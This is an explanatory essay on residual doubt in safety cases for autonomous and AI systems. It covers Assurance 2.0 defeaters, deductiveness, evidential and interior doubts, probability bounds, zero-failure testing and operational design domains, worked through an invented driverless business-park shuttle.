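# Residual doubt in safety cases for autonomous and AI systems, and the role of operational design domains

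## Safety cases, doubt and operating conditions

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The system's developers usually write it, first to satisfy themselves and then to persuade the people who decide whether the system may go into service, such as a regulator or an independent assessor. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the idea to the 1970s, when safety engineers began to ask for an argument that explained how a system's design, and the checks and tests made during its development, combine to make it safe. In the 1990s engineers gave the argument a fixed structure of claims based on evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "assurance case" because the same structure also serves for security and other properties. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim concerns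 safety.

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which takes a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). The draft Global Technical Regulation on the same subject sets no single performance figure for a vehicle to reach, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle is safe enough, and the authorities have to judge the argument.

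An argument of this kind can only organise reasons for believing that a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) insist in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that the reasons themselves must come from how engineers conceived and designed the system. They warn that developers who look for such reasons after building a system that uses machine learning may not find any, because these systems lack the kind of structure and design that could supply them.

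### Claims, side-claims and evidence

A safety case must establish its claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system and its surroundings. Sub-claims support the top claim, and further sub-claims support those, until each branch ends in evidence such as a test result, a measurement or an analysis of the design.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a small example from software testing. Developers want to show that their test process is sound, and they support this claim with three sub-claims: the test oracle (the means of judging whether each test's outcome is correct) is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software they tested is the software that will run. Their evidence that the oracle is sound is a record of extensive checks.

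All three sub-claims could be true and the test process could still be bad, if something else can go wrong that nobody has listed. The developers therefore add a side-claim, which is a statement that justifies the step from the sub-claims to the claim. Here it is that the three conditions are the only threats to the soundness of the test process. It needs evidence like any other claim, in this instance something like a hazard analysis of the testing. Written out in full, the argument runs: if nothing else threatens the test process, and the oracle is sound, and the procedure is sound, and the tested software is the real software, then the test process is sound. With S for the side-claim, A, B and D for the sub-claims and C for the claim, the step has the form

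S → ((A ∧ B ∧ D) → C),

which is logically equivalent to (S ∧ A ∧ B ∧ D) → C. In logic, then, the side-claim is one more sub-claim. Developers mark it off from the others because it has a different job.

With the side-claim, the step is deductive, so anyone who accepts the sub-claims and the side-claim must also accept the claim. Without it, the step is inductive, and the sub-claims only suggest the claim. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging cases, asks developers to use deductive steps wherever they can. They argue that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt, which people cannot examine.

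This strictness leaves the uncertainty in place, because the claim "These are the only three threats" is about as doubtful as the inferential leap it replaces. But somebody now has to defend that claim, and others can challenge it.

Evidence needs similar care, because logic alone cannot connect an observation to a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about something measured from a claim about something useful. For example, the developers have a record of how they checked the oracle. They would like to conclude from it that the oracle is sound, but a person has to judge whether the record is good enough reason to believe that.

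### Defeaters and their three fates

A doubt often starts as a vague feeling that some part of the case is wrong. As people investigate it, they sharpen it into a defeater, a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. In the testing example, the developers checked their oracle against the previous version of the system. A critic can record as a defeater that this check may be no evidence that the oracle is sound for the current version.

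Assurance 2.0 requires developers to search for objections like this, called defeaters. The search guards against bias, because people building a case for a system tend to interpret evidence in the system's favour. Once someone has raised a defeater and others have investigated it, there are three possible outcomes.

The developers may refute the defeater. If the system's requirements did not change between the two versions, the old check still counts and the claim stands. The developers keep the defeater and its refutation on file because the next reviewer is likely to have the same doubt. A complete refutation can be tedious to write, so Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers to leave it unfinished, with an explanation, once they are satisfied that the defeater fails. Some refutations in a finished case will therefore rest more on a person's judgement than on a complete argument.

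The investigation may also confirm the defeater, which Bloomfield and Rushby then call sustained. In their example, the requirements did change slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without more information about the oracle and the changes, the old check has no value as evidence. The developers have to check the oracle again or find a different argument. If a sustained defeater exposes a fault in the system and not only in the reasoning about it, the developers have to change the system too.

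Sustaining a defeater usually removes the developers' reason for believing a claim without proving the claim false. The oracle, for example, may still be good. Clarissa, the prototype software for Assurance 2.0, therefore allows a claim to be "unsupported" as well as true or false. As soon as someone attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim above that depends on it become unsupported. They regain support if the developers refute the defeater or repair the argument. However, if a defeater states the exact negation of a claim and the developers establish it, the claim is false.

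Some legitimate defeaters remain after every available revision. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that can tolerate two faults, which its designers have good reason to think is enough for any mission they expect, but a third fault could still occur. The developers can accept this possibility as a residual doubt, meaning a defeater that they could not eliminate or mitigate and knowingly leave in the case. They may do this only if they judge the risk tolerable, and they must record the decision.

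Residual risk is the likelihood that the residual doubt proves true and leads to harm, combined with how bad the harm would be. Engineers often confuse it with residual doubt, which is a weakness in an argument rather than a possible harm to people. Engineers could be equally unsure about a vehicle's brakes and its interior lighting, but the doubt about the brakes would carry far more risk.

### Why the case should be indefeasible and need not be certain

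Assurance 2.0 requires a finished case to be indefeasible, a concept Bloomfield and Rushby take from the theory of knowledge. A case is indefeasible when its authors have dealt with every doubt they have identified and are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.

A safety case cannot provide certainty, because its argument starts from observations and human judgements and its conclusion can be no firmer than they are. Nearly every safety case, for instance, depends on a side-claim that the developers have identified all the hazards, which nobody can know. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that an argument over a list of hazards shows only that the developers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe, which is weaker than showing that it is safe in all circumstances. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety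 cases*, describe the same limit for general-purpose AI models. They hold that in most practical safety cases developers cannot claim unequivocally, for example, that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The uncertainty comes from the form of the argument and the type and quality of the evidence, among other sources.

A safety case can be indefeasible even when doubts remain, provided the developers know about them, have examined them and have consciously accepted them. It is not indefeasible if there may be a doubt that nobody noticed, or if somebody noticed one and did nothing about it. Under this standard, developers and assessors can reach a point where they may stop work, which they could never do if certainty were required.

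Assessors cannot inspect the doubts that everyone has overlooked, so they have to judge how people searched for doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to hazard analysis, where engineers look at the record of the method and the diligence of the people who applied it, rather than simply counting the hazards found. A count of defeaters would also be easy to inflate with trivial variations. Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the developer's company to do part of the searching, because they think developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. Competent assessors could still disagree about which doubts are "credible" or which would change the decision, and a case that everybody considered indefeasible when it was approved may later turn out not to have been.

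### Assumptions and the operational design domain

Developers can also make a claim easier to defend by claiming less, and assumptions and operating conditions are two means of doing so.

An assumption is a statement that the argument takes as true without establishing it. A branch of the argument normally has to end in evidence, but under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, developers may mark an unsupported claim as an assumption, and the branch then counts as complete. The mark adds no evidence, but it lets readers see that the developers are relying on a claim they have not shown to be true. Some writers also use "assumption" for a side-claim, which does need support.

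The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from automated driving. Its usual definition is in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard by the vehicle engineers' association SAE International that is better known as J3016. The standard defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The 2021 edition is still current. BSI's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the British catalogue entry for the technically equivalent ISO document, lists it as current and under review. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of work on a revision to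 August 2023.

The definition of an ODD refers to the conditions for which the designers designed the vehicle. A vehicle can leave its ODD without coming to harm, and it can still be dangerous inside its ODD if the designers did their work badly. The safety case has to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe within its ODD.

An operational design domain (ODD) limits where and when the safety claim applies, and the developers claim nothing about safety outside those conditions. If the claim also depends on an assumption, then even inside the ODD the developers have shown the system to be safe only if that assumption is true.

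### An example: the business-park shuttle

The running example is an invented driverless shuttle that carries passengers along a fixed route through a business park. It operates only in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, and at no more than 30 km/h. The shuttle brakes when its camera-based pedestrian detector finds someone in its path. SAE International illustrates an operational design domain (ODD) with a similar example, a vehicle that operates only within a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph (about 40 km/h).

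The top claim of the shuttle's safety case is that the shuttle is acceptably safe for pedestrians when it runs without a driver on the business-park route, at up to 30 km/h, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain. A real case would also need claims about passengers, cyclists and other vehicles. Three sub-claims support the top claim:

1. The detector finds pedestrians in or near the shuttle's path reliably, and early enough for the shuttle to stop.
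2. The shuttle stops short of any pedestrian whom the detector has found in its path.
3. The shuttle runs only within its ODD, and comes to a safe stop if conditions leave the ODD during a trip.

The side-claim is that these three sub-claims cover every way the shuttle could pose an unacceptable risk to a pedestrian. Trials of the detector could supply evidence for the first sub-claim, and braking tests on dry and wet tarmac could supply it for the second. For the third, the developers could show that the shuttle stops when its rain and light sensors detect conditions outside the limits.

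Shortly after sunrise it is daylight, but the sun is low enough to shine straight into the camera. An assessor might record the defeater that the detector misses pedestrians against a low sun. If the developers test the detector at those hours and it does as well as at noon, they have refuted the defeater. If it misses people, they have to act, perhaps by adding a second type of sensor, or by starting the service later and ending it earlier so that low sun falls outside the ODD. Even if they change the hours, sunlight can still reflect off a glass office front into the camera at midday, and they cannot test every angle in every season. If they investigate this problem, judge the remaining risk tolerable and record their reasons, it becomes a residual doubt.

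The developers might also rely on the business park's owner to keep the hedges beside the crossings trimmed, because a tall hedge would hide a pedestrian from the camera until too late. This is an assumption, since they have no evidence that the owner will do this. If the hedges grow too high, the argument for the top claim no longer holds, even on a dry day at noon with the shuttle well inside its ODD.

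## Doubts inside the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby divide doubts about a safety case into three kinds. Deductiveness doubts concern whether the developers left something out of a list of sub-claims, evidential doubts concern whether they read too much into their evidence, and interior doubts concern whether they used good reasoning where it does not apply. Bloomfield and Rushby want the people who validate a case to look for residual doubts of all three kinds, and they use the same classification to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the claim is false.

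### Deductiveness doubts

A deductiveness doubt is a doubt that the sub-claims entail the claim. It usually arises because someone suspects that the developers left out a possibility.

Bloomfield and Rushby return to the system that can tolerate two faults. The case for such a system will presumably contain a step that divides the claim by the number and nature of the faults, with sub-claims for no fault, one fault and two faults. This step is not deductive, because no sub-claim covers a third fault, however unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to keep a defeater attached to the step as a residual doubt, although developers could instead record an assumption that no third fault will occur.

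The weak point in the shuttle's safety case is the side-claim that the list of sub-claims is complete. Suppose the shuttle pulls in at a stop, and its automatic door swings out and knocks over somebody walking past. The detector and brakes worked and the shuttle was inside its ODD, so all three sub-claims were true, but the top claim would be false if the door did this often enough.

The developers can add a fourth sub-claim about the door, or they can use the existing argument to support a weaker claim, that the shuttle is safe for pedestrians while it is moving, and combine this with a separate argument about stops. Either way, the list is better but they still cannot prove that it is complete, which leaves a residual deductiveness doubt.

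### Evidential doubts

An evidential doubt is a doubt about what a piece of evidence, or a whole type of evidence, shows. Developers already weigh each piece of evidence when they decide whether to accept it, so Bloomfield and Rushby reserve the category mainly for small doubts that affect many pieces of evidence in the same way.

Their example is static analysis, in which a tool examines program code without running it and tries to prove that certain errors cannot occur. It raises an alarm wherever it cannot find a proof. Many of these alarms are false, so reviewers check them and dismiss the false ones, but they sometimes dismiss a real error too.

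The developers could lower their confidence a little in every claim that depends on such a review. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this would spread the doubt across many separate steps, where nobody would notice the total. Suppose reviewers dismissed 200 alarms and each dismissal had a 0.1% chance of being wrong. No single dismissal would look worrying, but if the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one dismissal is wrong is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Stating one residual doubt about the reviews as a whole keeps this combined risk visible.

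The shuttle's developers also depend on human reviewers. To score the detector, they have reviewers mark every pedestrian in the trial footage, then count how many of those the detector found. The reviewer and the detector may both miss a pedestrian in dark clothes under a tree. That pedestrian is then left out of the count, which makes the score too high.

The score can mislead even if the reviewers mark every pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a self-driving car's vision system may misread a single frame, which has no consequences if it reads the neighboring frames correctly, or it may persistently misread some scenes. If the shuttle's camera takes 100 frames of each pedestrian as it approaches, a detector that fails on 1% of frames might miss one frame per pedestrian, which hardly matters, or it might miss one pedestrian in 100 for the whole approach.

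Developers can also end up more confident in a claim than their evidence alone would justify. The probability of a claim C given the evidence E, P(C | E), may be high simply because C was already very probable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest assessing how much the evidence contributes with measures such as Good's, log[P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)], where ¬C means that C is false. This measure is large when the evidence is much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

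Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, apply this thinking to software tests whose oracle may be wrong. With figures that they admit they made up, a correct program passes its tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time, a ratio of only about 3 to 1. Passing raises confidence that the program is correct to 99.49%, but their figures imply that it was already about 98.5% before testing. If the developers first make sure that the specification is testable, which makes a correct oracle more likely, an incorrect program passes only 13.33% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5 to 1.

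### Interior doubts

An interior doubt is a doubt about whether a step of reasoning applies in the context where the developers have used it, even though people accept the step as deductively valid.

For example, the shuttle's developers have measured its stopping distance on a test track and use a standard braking formula to conclude that it will stop in time on the route. The formula is sound and nobody disputes the arithmetic, but an assessor might still find the written justification thin, perhaps because the developers cite experience with ordinary minibuses and say little about why it applies to a light electric shuttle. Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to write a more convincing justification, but allow this sort of doubt to remain as residual doubt in some circumstances.

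They do not allow it if the assessor suspects that the step is wrong. Suppose the formula is for level ground and part of the route runs downhill. If the shuttle brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 30 km/h, it stops in about 7 metres on the flat. On a slope of 8% it needs a little over 8 metres, and the extra distance could be enough to hit somebody. The developers have to investigate until they either show that the step holds on the slope or replace it.

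Bloomfield and Rushby set the strict rule because such a doubt could have serious consequences if it turned out to be true. The argument for the two-fault system still holds for every mission with up to two faults, and the designers can say exactly what would make it fail and estimate how often that would happen. But if a step in an argument is wrong, true sub-claims give no reason to believe the claim, and all the evidence beneath that step may be irrelevant. The developers then have no basis for estimating the risk, so they cannot honestly judge it tolerable. They also have less excuse for leaving the doubt unresolved, since they can usually settle it by checking their reasoning, whereas checking cannot prevent a third fault.

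A weakness of the rule is that "the justification is unconvincing" and "the step may be wrong" are hard to tell apart. A reviewer who finds a justification unconvincing often partly doubts the step too, and developers near a deadline would have a motive to record only the milder doubt, the one about the justification.

The line between interior and deductiveness doubts is not sharp either. One could say the developers left the slope out of their sub-claims, which would make this a deductiveness doubt. The two kinds of doubt are logically indistinguishable here, because in both cases the sub-claims are true and the claim is false. The classification matters in practice because developers may leave a missing possibility in the case as a residual doubt, but not a step they think is wrong.

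Barrett and colleagues restate the three kinds of doubt for general-purpose AI and define deductiveness doubt more loosely, as concern about whether the reasoning is logically coherent. The narrower definition is more useful, because an argument that overlooks a third fault can still be coherent. They add a fourth kind, contextual doubt, for external factors the developer does not control.

### An upper limit on the probability that the claim is false

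Bloomfield and Rushby combine the three kinds in a bound on P(¬C), the probability that the claim C is false. The derivation depends on whether every step of the argument is deductive, and on two further properties of the argument:

- It is valid if the steps fit together, so that each step uses exactly the claim that the step below delivers.
- It is sound if, in addition, all its premises are true. The premises are the evidence steps and the interior steps of reasoning.

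Start by dividing the ways in which C could be false according to whether the argument is deductive:

P(¬C) = P(¬C and deductive) + P(¬C and not deductive).

The last term cannot be larger than the probability that the argument is not deductive, whatever happens to C. Therefore

P(¬C) ≤ P(¬C and deductive) + P(not deductive).

Next, divide the first term on the right according to whether the argument is valid. Software can check validity mechanically, so Bloomfield and Rushby assume that the developers have already thrown out any invalid argument. The probability of an invalid one is then zero, and

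P(¬C and deductive) = P(¬C and deductive and valid).

Now divide this according to whether the argument is sound. If an argument is deductive, valid and sound, its conclusion is true, so the probability that C is false in that case is zero. Only unsound arguments remain:

P(¬C and deductive and valid) ≤ P(deductive and valid but not sound).

Putting these together gives

P(¬C) ≤ P(not deductive) + P(deductive and valid but not sound).

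The first term is the probability that some deductiveness doubt is true. A deductive and valid argument can only be unsound if an evidence step or an interior step fails, so the second term is at most the probability of the evidential doubts plus the probability of the interior doubts. The result is

P(claim false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

Bloomfield and Rushby derive the bound using conditional probabilities, but in two places they multiply by a joint probability where they should use a conditional one. The final bound is still correct, as the version above shows.

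Suppose the shuttle's developers assign a probability of 0.005 to having left out some danger like the door, 0.02 to their evidence having misled them, and 0.005 to the braking formula not fitting the shuttle. The probability that the top claim is false is then at most 0.005 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.03, so they can be at least 97% confident in it. This leaves up to a 3% chance that the shuttle is not acceptably safe, which does not mean that it will injure someone on three trips in a hundred.

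The bound is conservative in two ways. First, it adds the three probabilities as if no two doubts could be true together. This makes little difference when the probabilities are small. If the three doubts were independent, the probability that at least one was true would be 2.98%, and if they overlapped as much as possible it would be 2%. Second, it counts the claim as false whenever a doubt is true. The claim could still hold, since the developers might have overlooked a danger that turns out to be harmless, or the braking formula might be off by only a few centimetres. If a true doubt made the claim false only one time in five, the bound would drop from 3% to 0.6%.

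However, the bound covers only doubts that somebody has identified. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probability that the argument is not deductive equals the combined probability of the listed deductiveness doubts only if the list is complete. If there were a further 5% chance of a problem that nobody had thought of, the probability that the claim is false could be up to 8%, but the developers' sum would still be 3%. The developers can add a general defeater that something is missing and assign it a probability, but that probability would be a guess about unknown problems, and it might well be the largest in the sum.

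Some doubt can also be overlooked because "sound" is used in two senses. The derivation works only if the premises of a sound argument are true, but elsewhere Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument sound when its steps are justified well enough for people to accept them as true. Assessors can check only the justification, so a favourable verdict on soundness does not justify setting the evidential and interior terms to zero.

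All three figures are also personal judgements. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a case and got implausible results from all of them by altering the inventors' examples. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the exact values, and in the 2025 report they stopped recommending adding up doubts as a general way to carry confidence up through an argument. The bound is most useful for comparing sources of doubt. For the shuttle, two thirds of the total comes from the evidence, so the developers would do better to spend their next month on trials than on the braking formula.

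### What tests without a failure can show

More trials would reduce the evidential doubt, but slowly. Suppose the detector has an unknown probability p of missing a pedestrian, and the developers run n independent trials without a miss. The probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

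The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. If p were higher than 3/n, the detector would have less than a 5% chance of getting through n trials without a miss. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound on p.

After 3,000 encounters with pedestrians without a miss, the shuttle's developers could therefore say that the detector misses no more than about 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If 200 people a day cross in front of the shuttle, a detector with that miss rate would miss someone every five days on average. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the developers would need 300,000 encounters without a miss, which would take more than four years at the same rate.

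Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their benchmark was the death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate) to show with 95% confidence that their own rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A much larger fleet would be quicker, but the public would be exposed to the risk while the company was still collecting its evidence.

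The test is also hard to pass. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, with only a one-in-twenty chance of none. If one death occurred, the same conclusion would require about 435 million miles.

These figures apply only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Three thousand encounters with the same forty office workers are not three thousand independent trials. Retraining produces a different detector, so the developers then have to repeat the trials or explain why the old results still apply.

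Entering 5% as the evidential doubt in the three-part bound would also be a mistake, because 5% is the chance that a detector just bad enough to make the claim false would pass the test. The chance that the claim is false after the detector has passed depends on what the developers had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose a bad detector passes 5% of the time and a good one always passes. Developers who began with even odds would be left with a doubt of about 4.8%, and those who were already 90% confident with about 0.6%.

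For this reason, tests are more persuasive when the developers have other grounds for confidence, such as a design they understand. Bloomfield and Rushby add that once a system has passed many tests, another pass is unsurprising, so a different type of evidence will usually raise confidence more. For software, they suggest following successful tests with static analysis. But no finite number of trials makes 3/n zero, so some evidential doubt always remains.

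### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters

An older classification comes from work on defeasible reasoning, in which people may have to withdraw a conclusion when they learn more. The philosopher John Pollock separated rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and engineers at Carnegie Mellon University later added undermining ones. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein use all three types in a method that became known as eliminative argumentation. Their principle, which goes back to Francis Bacon, is that a claim is justified only to the extent that people have eliminated reasons for doubting it. In this method, a successful test supports a claim only if someone can say which doubt it removes.

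They illustrate the types with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The objection that Tweety is a penguin is a rebutting defeater, because it gives a counterexample to the claim. If Tweety turns out to be a bat, the evidence that Tweety is a bird was wrong, which is an undermining defeater. If Tweety is a young bird that has not learned to fly, the premise is true but the conclusion is in doubt, which is an undercutting defeater.

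Their engineering example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. They raise two undermining defeaters, that the experts reviewed an old design and that the logs are inaccurate. There are also four undercutting defeaters: the review process was deficient, there were too few user trials, the users were atypical, and the conditions of use were atypical.

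Goodenough and colleagues suppose that the developers have eliminated the first four of the six doubts. They write the confidence as 4|6, which they read as "4 out of 6" and do not treat as a fraction. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this measure leaves open how much confidence each eliminated defeater adds, and that other researchers have criticised it. The score would be the same whether the two remaining doubts were trivial or fatal. Goodenough and colleagues are more interested in what the remaining doubts are than in the total. They call these doubts residual even though nobody has yet examined and accepted them, which Assurance 2.0 would require before using that term.

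The two classifications cut across each other, as some doubts about the shuttle show:

| Doubt about the shuttle | Kind in Assurance 2.0 | Type of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-claims leave out the danger from the door | Deductiveness | Undercutting |
| Reviewers failed to mark some pedestrians in the footage | Evidential | Undermining |
| 3,000 encounters are too few | Evidential | Undercutting |
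| The braking formula may not fit this shuttle | Interior | Undercutting |
| In a trial, the shuttle failed to stop for somebody | None until someone finds the cause | Rebutting |

The clearest addition to the three kinds is the rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think that a claim is false. The other three concern the support for a claim. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the presence of a hazard as a rebutting defeater for a claim that a system is safe. The three-part bound implies that if the top claim of a valid argument is false, then a list somewhere is incomplete, some evidence has misled people or a step does not apply. But an engineer who watches the shuttle fail to stop has reason to doubt the claim long before anyone can say which of these happened.

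The older types also separate evidential doubts that need different remedies. If reviewers failed to mark pedestrians, the record is faulty, and the developers can correct it by going through the same footage again. If the record is accurate but covers too few encounters, they need new trials.

However, undercutting is a very broad type of defeater. It includes both a missing possibility and a step that may be wrong, so developers who use only the older types could easily miss the rule that they must never leave a suspect step in the case. Later versions of eliminative argumentation mark the steps that are safe from undercutting. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes an "Is OK" mark for an inference rule that has no undercutting defeaters and whose premise is deductively equivalent to its conclusion. This is stricter than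 Bloomfield and Rushby's deductive step, in which the sub-claims only have to entail the claim.

### Assurance deficits

Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and others use a broader idea, the assurance deficit, which is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a safety case. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* mentions questionable reasoning, inadequate evidence and general uncertainty as deficits that a case should address. The first two fit easily among the three kinds of doubt. General uncertainty fits less well, because a defeater must state a reason for doubt, while a deficit can exist even when nobody has such a reason.

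For example, the shuttle's developers may have run all their trials between April and September. They have no particular reason to think that the detector does worse in winter, so they have not recorded a defeater. But they do not know that it does as well in winter, and this gap is already a deficit. Once they notice it, they can turn it into an evidential doubt by asking whether heavy coats and umbrellas affect detection. They are more likely to notice it if they list what they do not know as well as what they think might be wrong.

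A deficit can lower confidence in the safety argument without contradicting anything in it. Developers can therefore address deficits in a separate confidence argument, which explains why people should believe the safety argument. According to *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that companies include a confidence argument when they submit an assurance case. The separation keeps the main argument short, but readers have to consult a second document to learn how weak a step is. In Assurance 2.0, they would find the defeater attached to the step.

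Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report comes closer to this broader view. They now prefer the term residual "concerns", because in their calculations "doubt" means one minus the confidence in a claim, and a residual concern can be a vague worry that nobody can tie to a particular step. They also separate aleatoric uncertainty, which is in the world itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what people know. How many sensors will fail on a mission is an aleatoric uncertainty, and the missing winter trials leave an epistemic one. They think developers can reduce both kinds by spending more but cannot eliminate either.

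## Doubts from the environment and outside events

Barrett and colleagues intend their fourth kind of doubt, contextual doubt, to cover outside factors that significantly affect the system's safety. For the shuttle, these could include the weather, other traffic and people walking through the business park, which the developers do not choose as they do the camera and brakes.

They argue that Bloomfield and Rushby's three kinds of doubt concern the safety case itself, and so may miss some of the uncertainty about advanced AI, particularly about external factors and future developments. They connect contextual doubt with the ODD and with developers' assumptions about the operating environment. They suggest that one way to manage this doubt is to keep monitoring the safety case while the system operates. They present the category as a conjecture and call their analysis preliminary.

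### Whether contextual doubt is a separate kind

Bloomfield and Rushby name the environment as one source of residual doubt, alongside the limits of human review and of automated analysis. Their example is the same two-fault system that they class as a deductiveness doubt. They also use "the system" to mean the system in its operating context, so in their terms a claim about the shuttle is also a claim about the business park.

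On this reading, the three kinds record where a doubt sits in the argument, and the environment is an origin that can produce any of them. On the other reading, contextual doubt is a fourth kind, and what sets it apart is who can deal with it and how. The two schemes sort four doubts about the shuttle differently:

| Doubt about the shuttle | Three kinds, with the origin noted separately | Four kinds |
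|---|---|---|
| Delivery robots start to use the route, and the shuttle could push one into a pedestrian | Deductiveness, from the environment | Contextual |
| People learn that the shuttle always stops, and cross closer in front of it than they did in the trials | Evidential, from the environment | Contextual |
| Wet leaves cover the road in October, and the braking formula assumes clean tarmac | Interior, from the environment | Contextual |
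| Reviewers failed to mark some pedestrians in the trial footage | Evidential, from human review | Evidential |

The case for a fourth kind of doubt is that the developers cannot settle the first three doubts just by checking their own work. Going through the footage again will not tell them whether a tenant will buy delivery robots next year. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) says that engineers who notice a hazard while writing the specification pass it up to the systems engineers, who may add a new safety requirement. Once the shuttle is in service, the first person to notice a hazard may be a groundsman, who has no part in that process unless somebody includes him.

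However, a fourth kind of doubt fits badly with the upper limit on the probability that the claim is false. Any contextual doubt that could make the claim false is already in one of the limit's three terms, so a fourth term would count it twice. Barrett and colleagues' checklist of defeaters also supports leaving out a fourth kind. It puts attackers and unexpected uses under uncertainty about the future, but dependence on other systems under completeness, which is where a deductiveness doubt would go.

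Treating the wet leaves as a contextual doubt creates a more practical problem. If the developers suspect that the braking formula fails on leaves, they have a serious interior doubt, which Assurance 2.0 forbids them to leave in the case. If they could file it as contextual and promise to monitor the road, they might start the service in October with a step in the argument that they believe is wrong. It is safer to record both where each doubt sits in the argument, which determines whether the developers may leave it there, and where it came from, which helps them decide who should watch for it.

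### How a complex environment becomes doubt in the argument

In *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML*, Burton and Herd (2023) hold that developers' ability to argue that a machine-learning function is safe depends on the complexity of the task, the environment and the model, and on the training and test data. Their longer article, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), traces how uncertainty from the environment carries over into the safety argument.

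Nobody can model an environment like traffic completely. In the business park, sunlight strikes the glass office fronts at an angle that changes through the year. The shuttle's camera has limited resolution and a limited field of view, so glare may leave only a few usable pixels of somebody standing by a door. The detector interprets those pixels with a model learned from other pictures, and it may mistake them for part of the building. The developers have a similar difficulty, because they have to infer how the shuttle will behave in service from a limited number of trials.

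The article describes two resulting shortcomings, using terms from ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles. A specification insufficiency means the developers did not define safe behaviour completely enough for the situations that can reasonably arise. A performance insufficiency means the system does not reliably do what they specified. For example, the detector may fail on a scene unlike any it has processed before, or respond differently to two nearly identical scenes. Either insufficiency can cause an accident even when no component has broken and the software has no bug.

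Specification insufficiencies come largely from the semantic gap, the "gap between intended and specified functionality". People's intentions for a system are partly unspoken and ambiguous, and they cover more situations than any written specification does. Suppose a fire alarm goes off in the business park, and a steward stands in the road to wave traffic away from the entrance. The shuttle detects a pedestrian in its path and stops, as specified, blocking the fire engine. A minibus driver would have understood the gesture, so nobody had needed to write down what it meant.

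*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) gives three causes of the semantic gap: the unpredictability of the environment, the complexity of the system and of its interactions with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions from a person to a system that does not understand the context the way the person did. All three contribute to the problem with the fire engine.

A specification insufficiency usually appears in the argument as a deductiveness doubt, because the vehicle can do something unsafe even when all the sub-claims are true. A performance insufficiency more often appears as an evidential doubt about whether the trials would have revealed it.

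The longer article also states the problem mathematically. Let i be an input, such as a camera image, and M(i) the model's output for it. A(i) means that the input satisfies the developers' assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the system, and G(i, M(i)) means that the output meets the safety requirements. Ideally, for every input i,

A(i) → G(i, M(i)).

No realistic learned model achieves this, so the developers aim for a probability instead:

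P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion, and each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs within the ODD. But nobody knows exactly how often each input occurs. The developers can only measure the failure rate λ in their samples and show that 1 − λ ≥ AC, which treats all the samples as equally likely.

Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians without umbrellas and 5% of those with them. If one pedestrian in ten carries an umbrella in the test footage, the measured miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, and the detector meets the 99% detection criterion. In a drizzly month when half of pedestrians carry umbrellas, the miss rate is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%, and the detector fails the criterion even though it hasn't changed and the shuttle has stayed inside its ODD.

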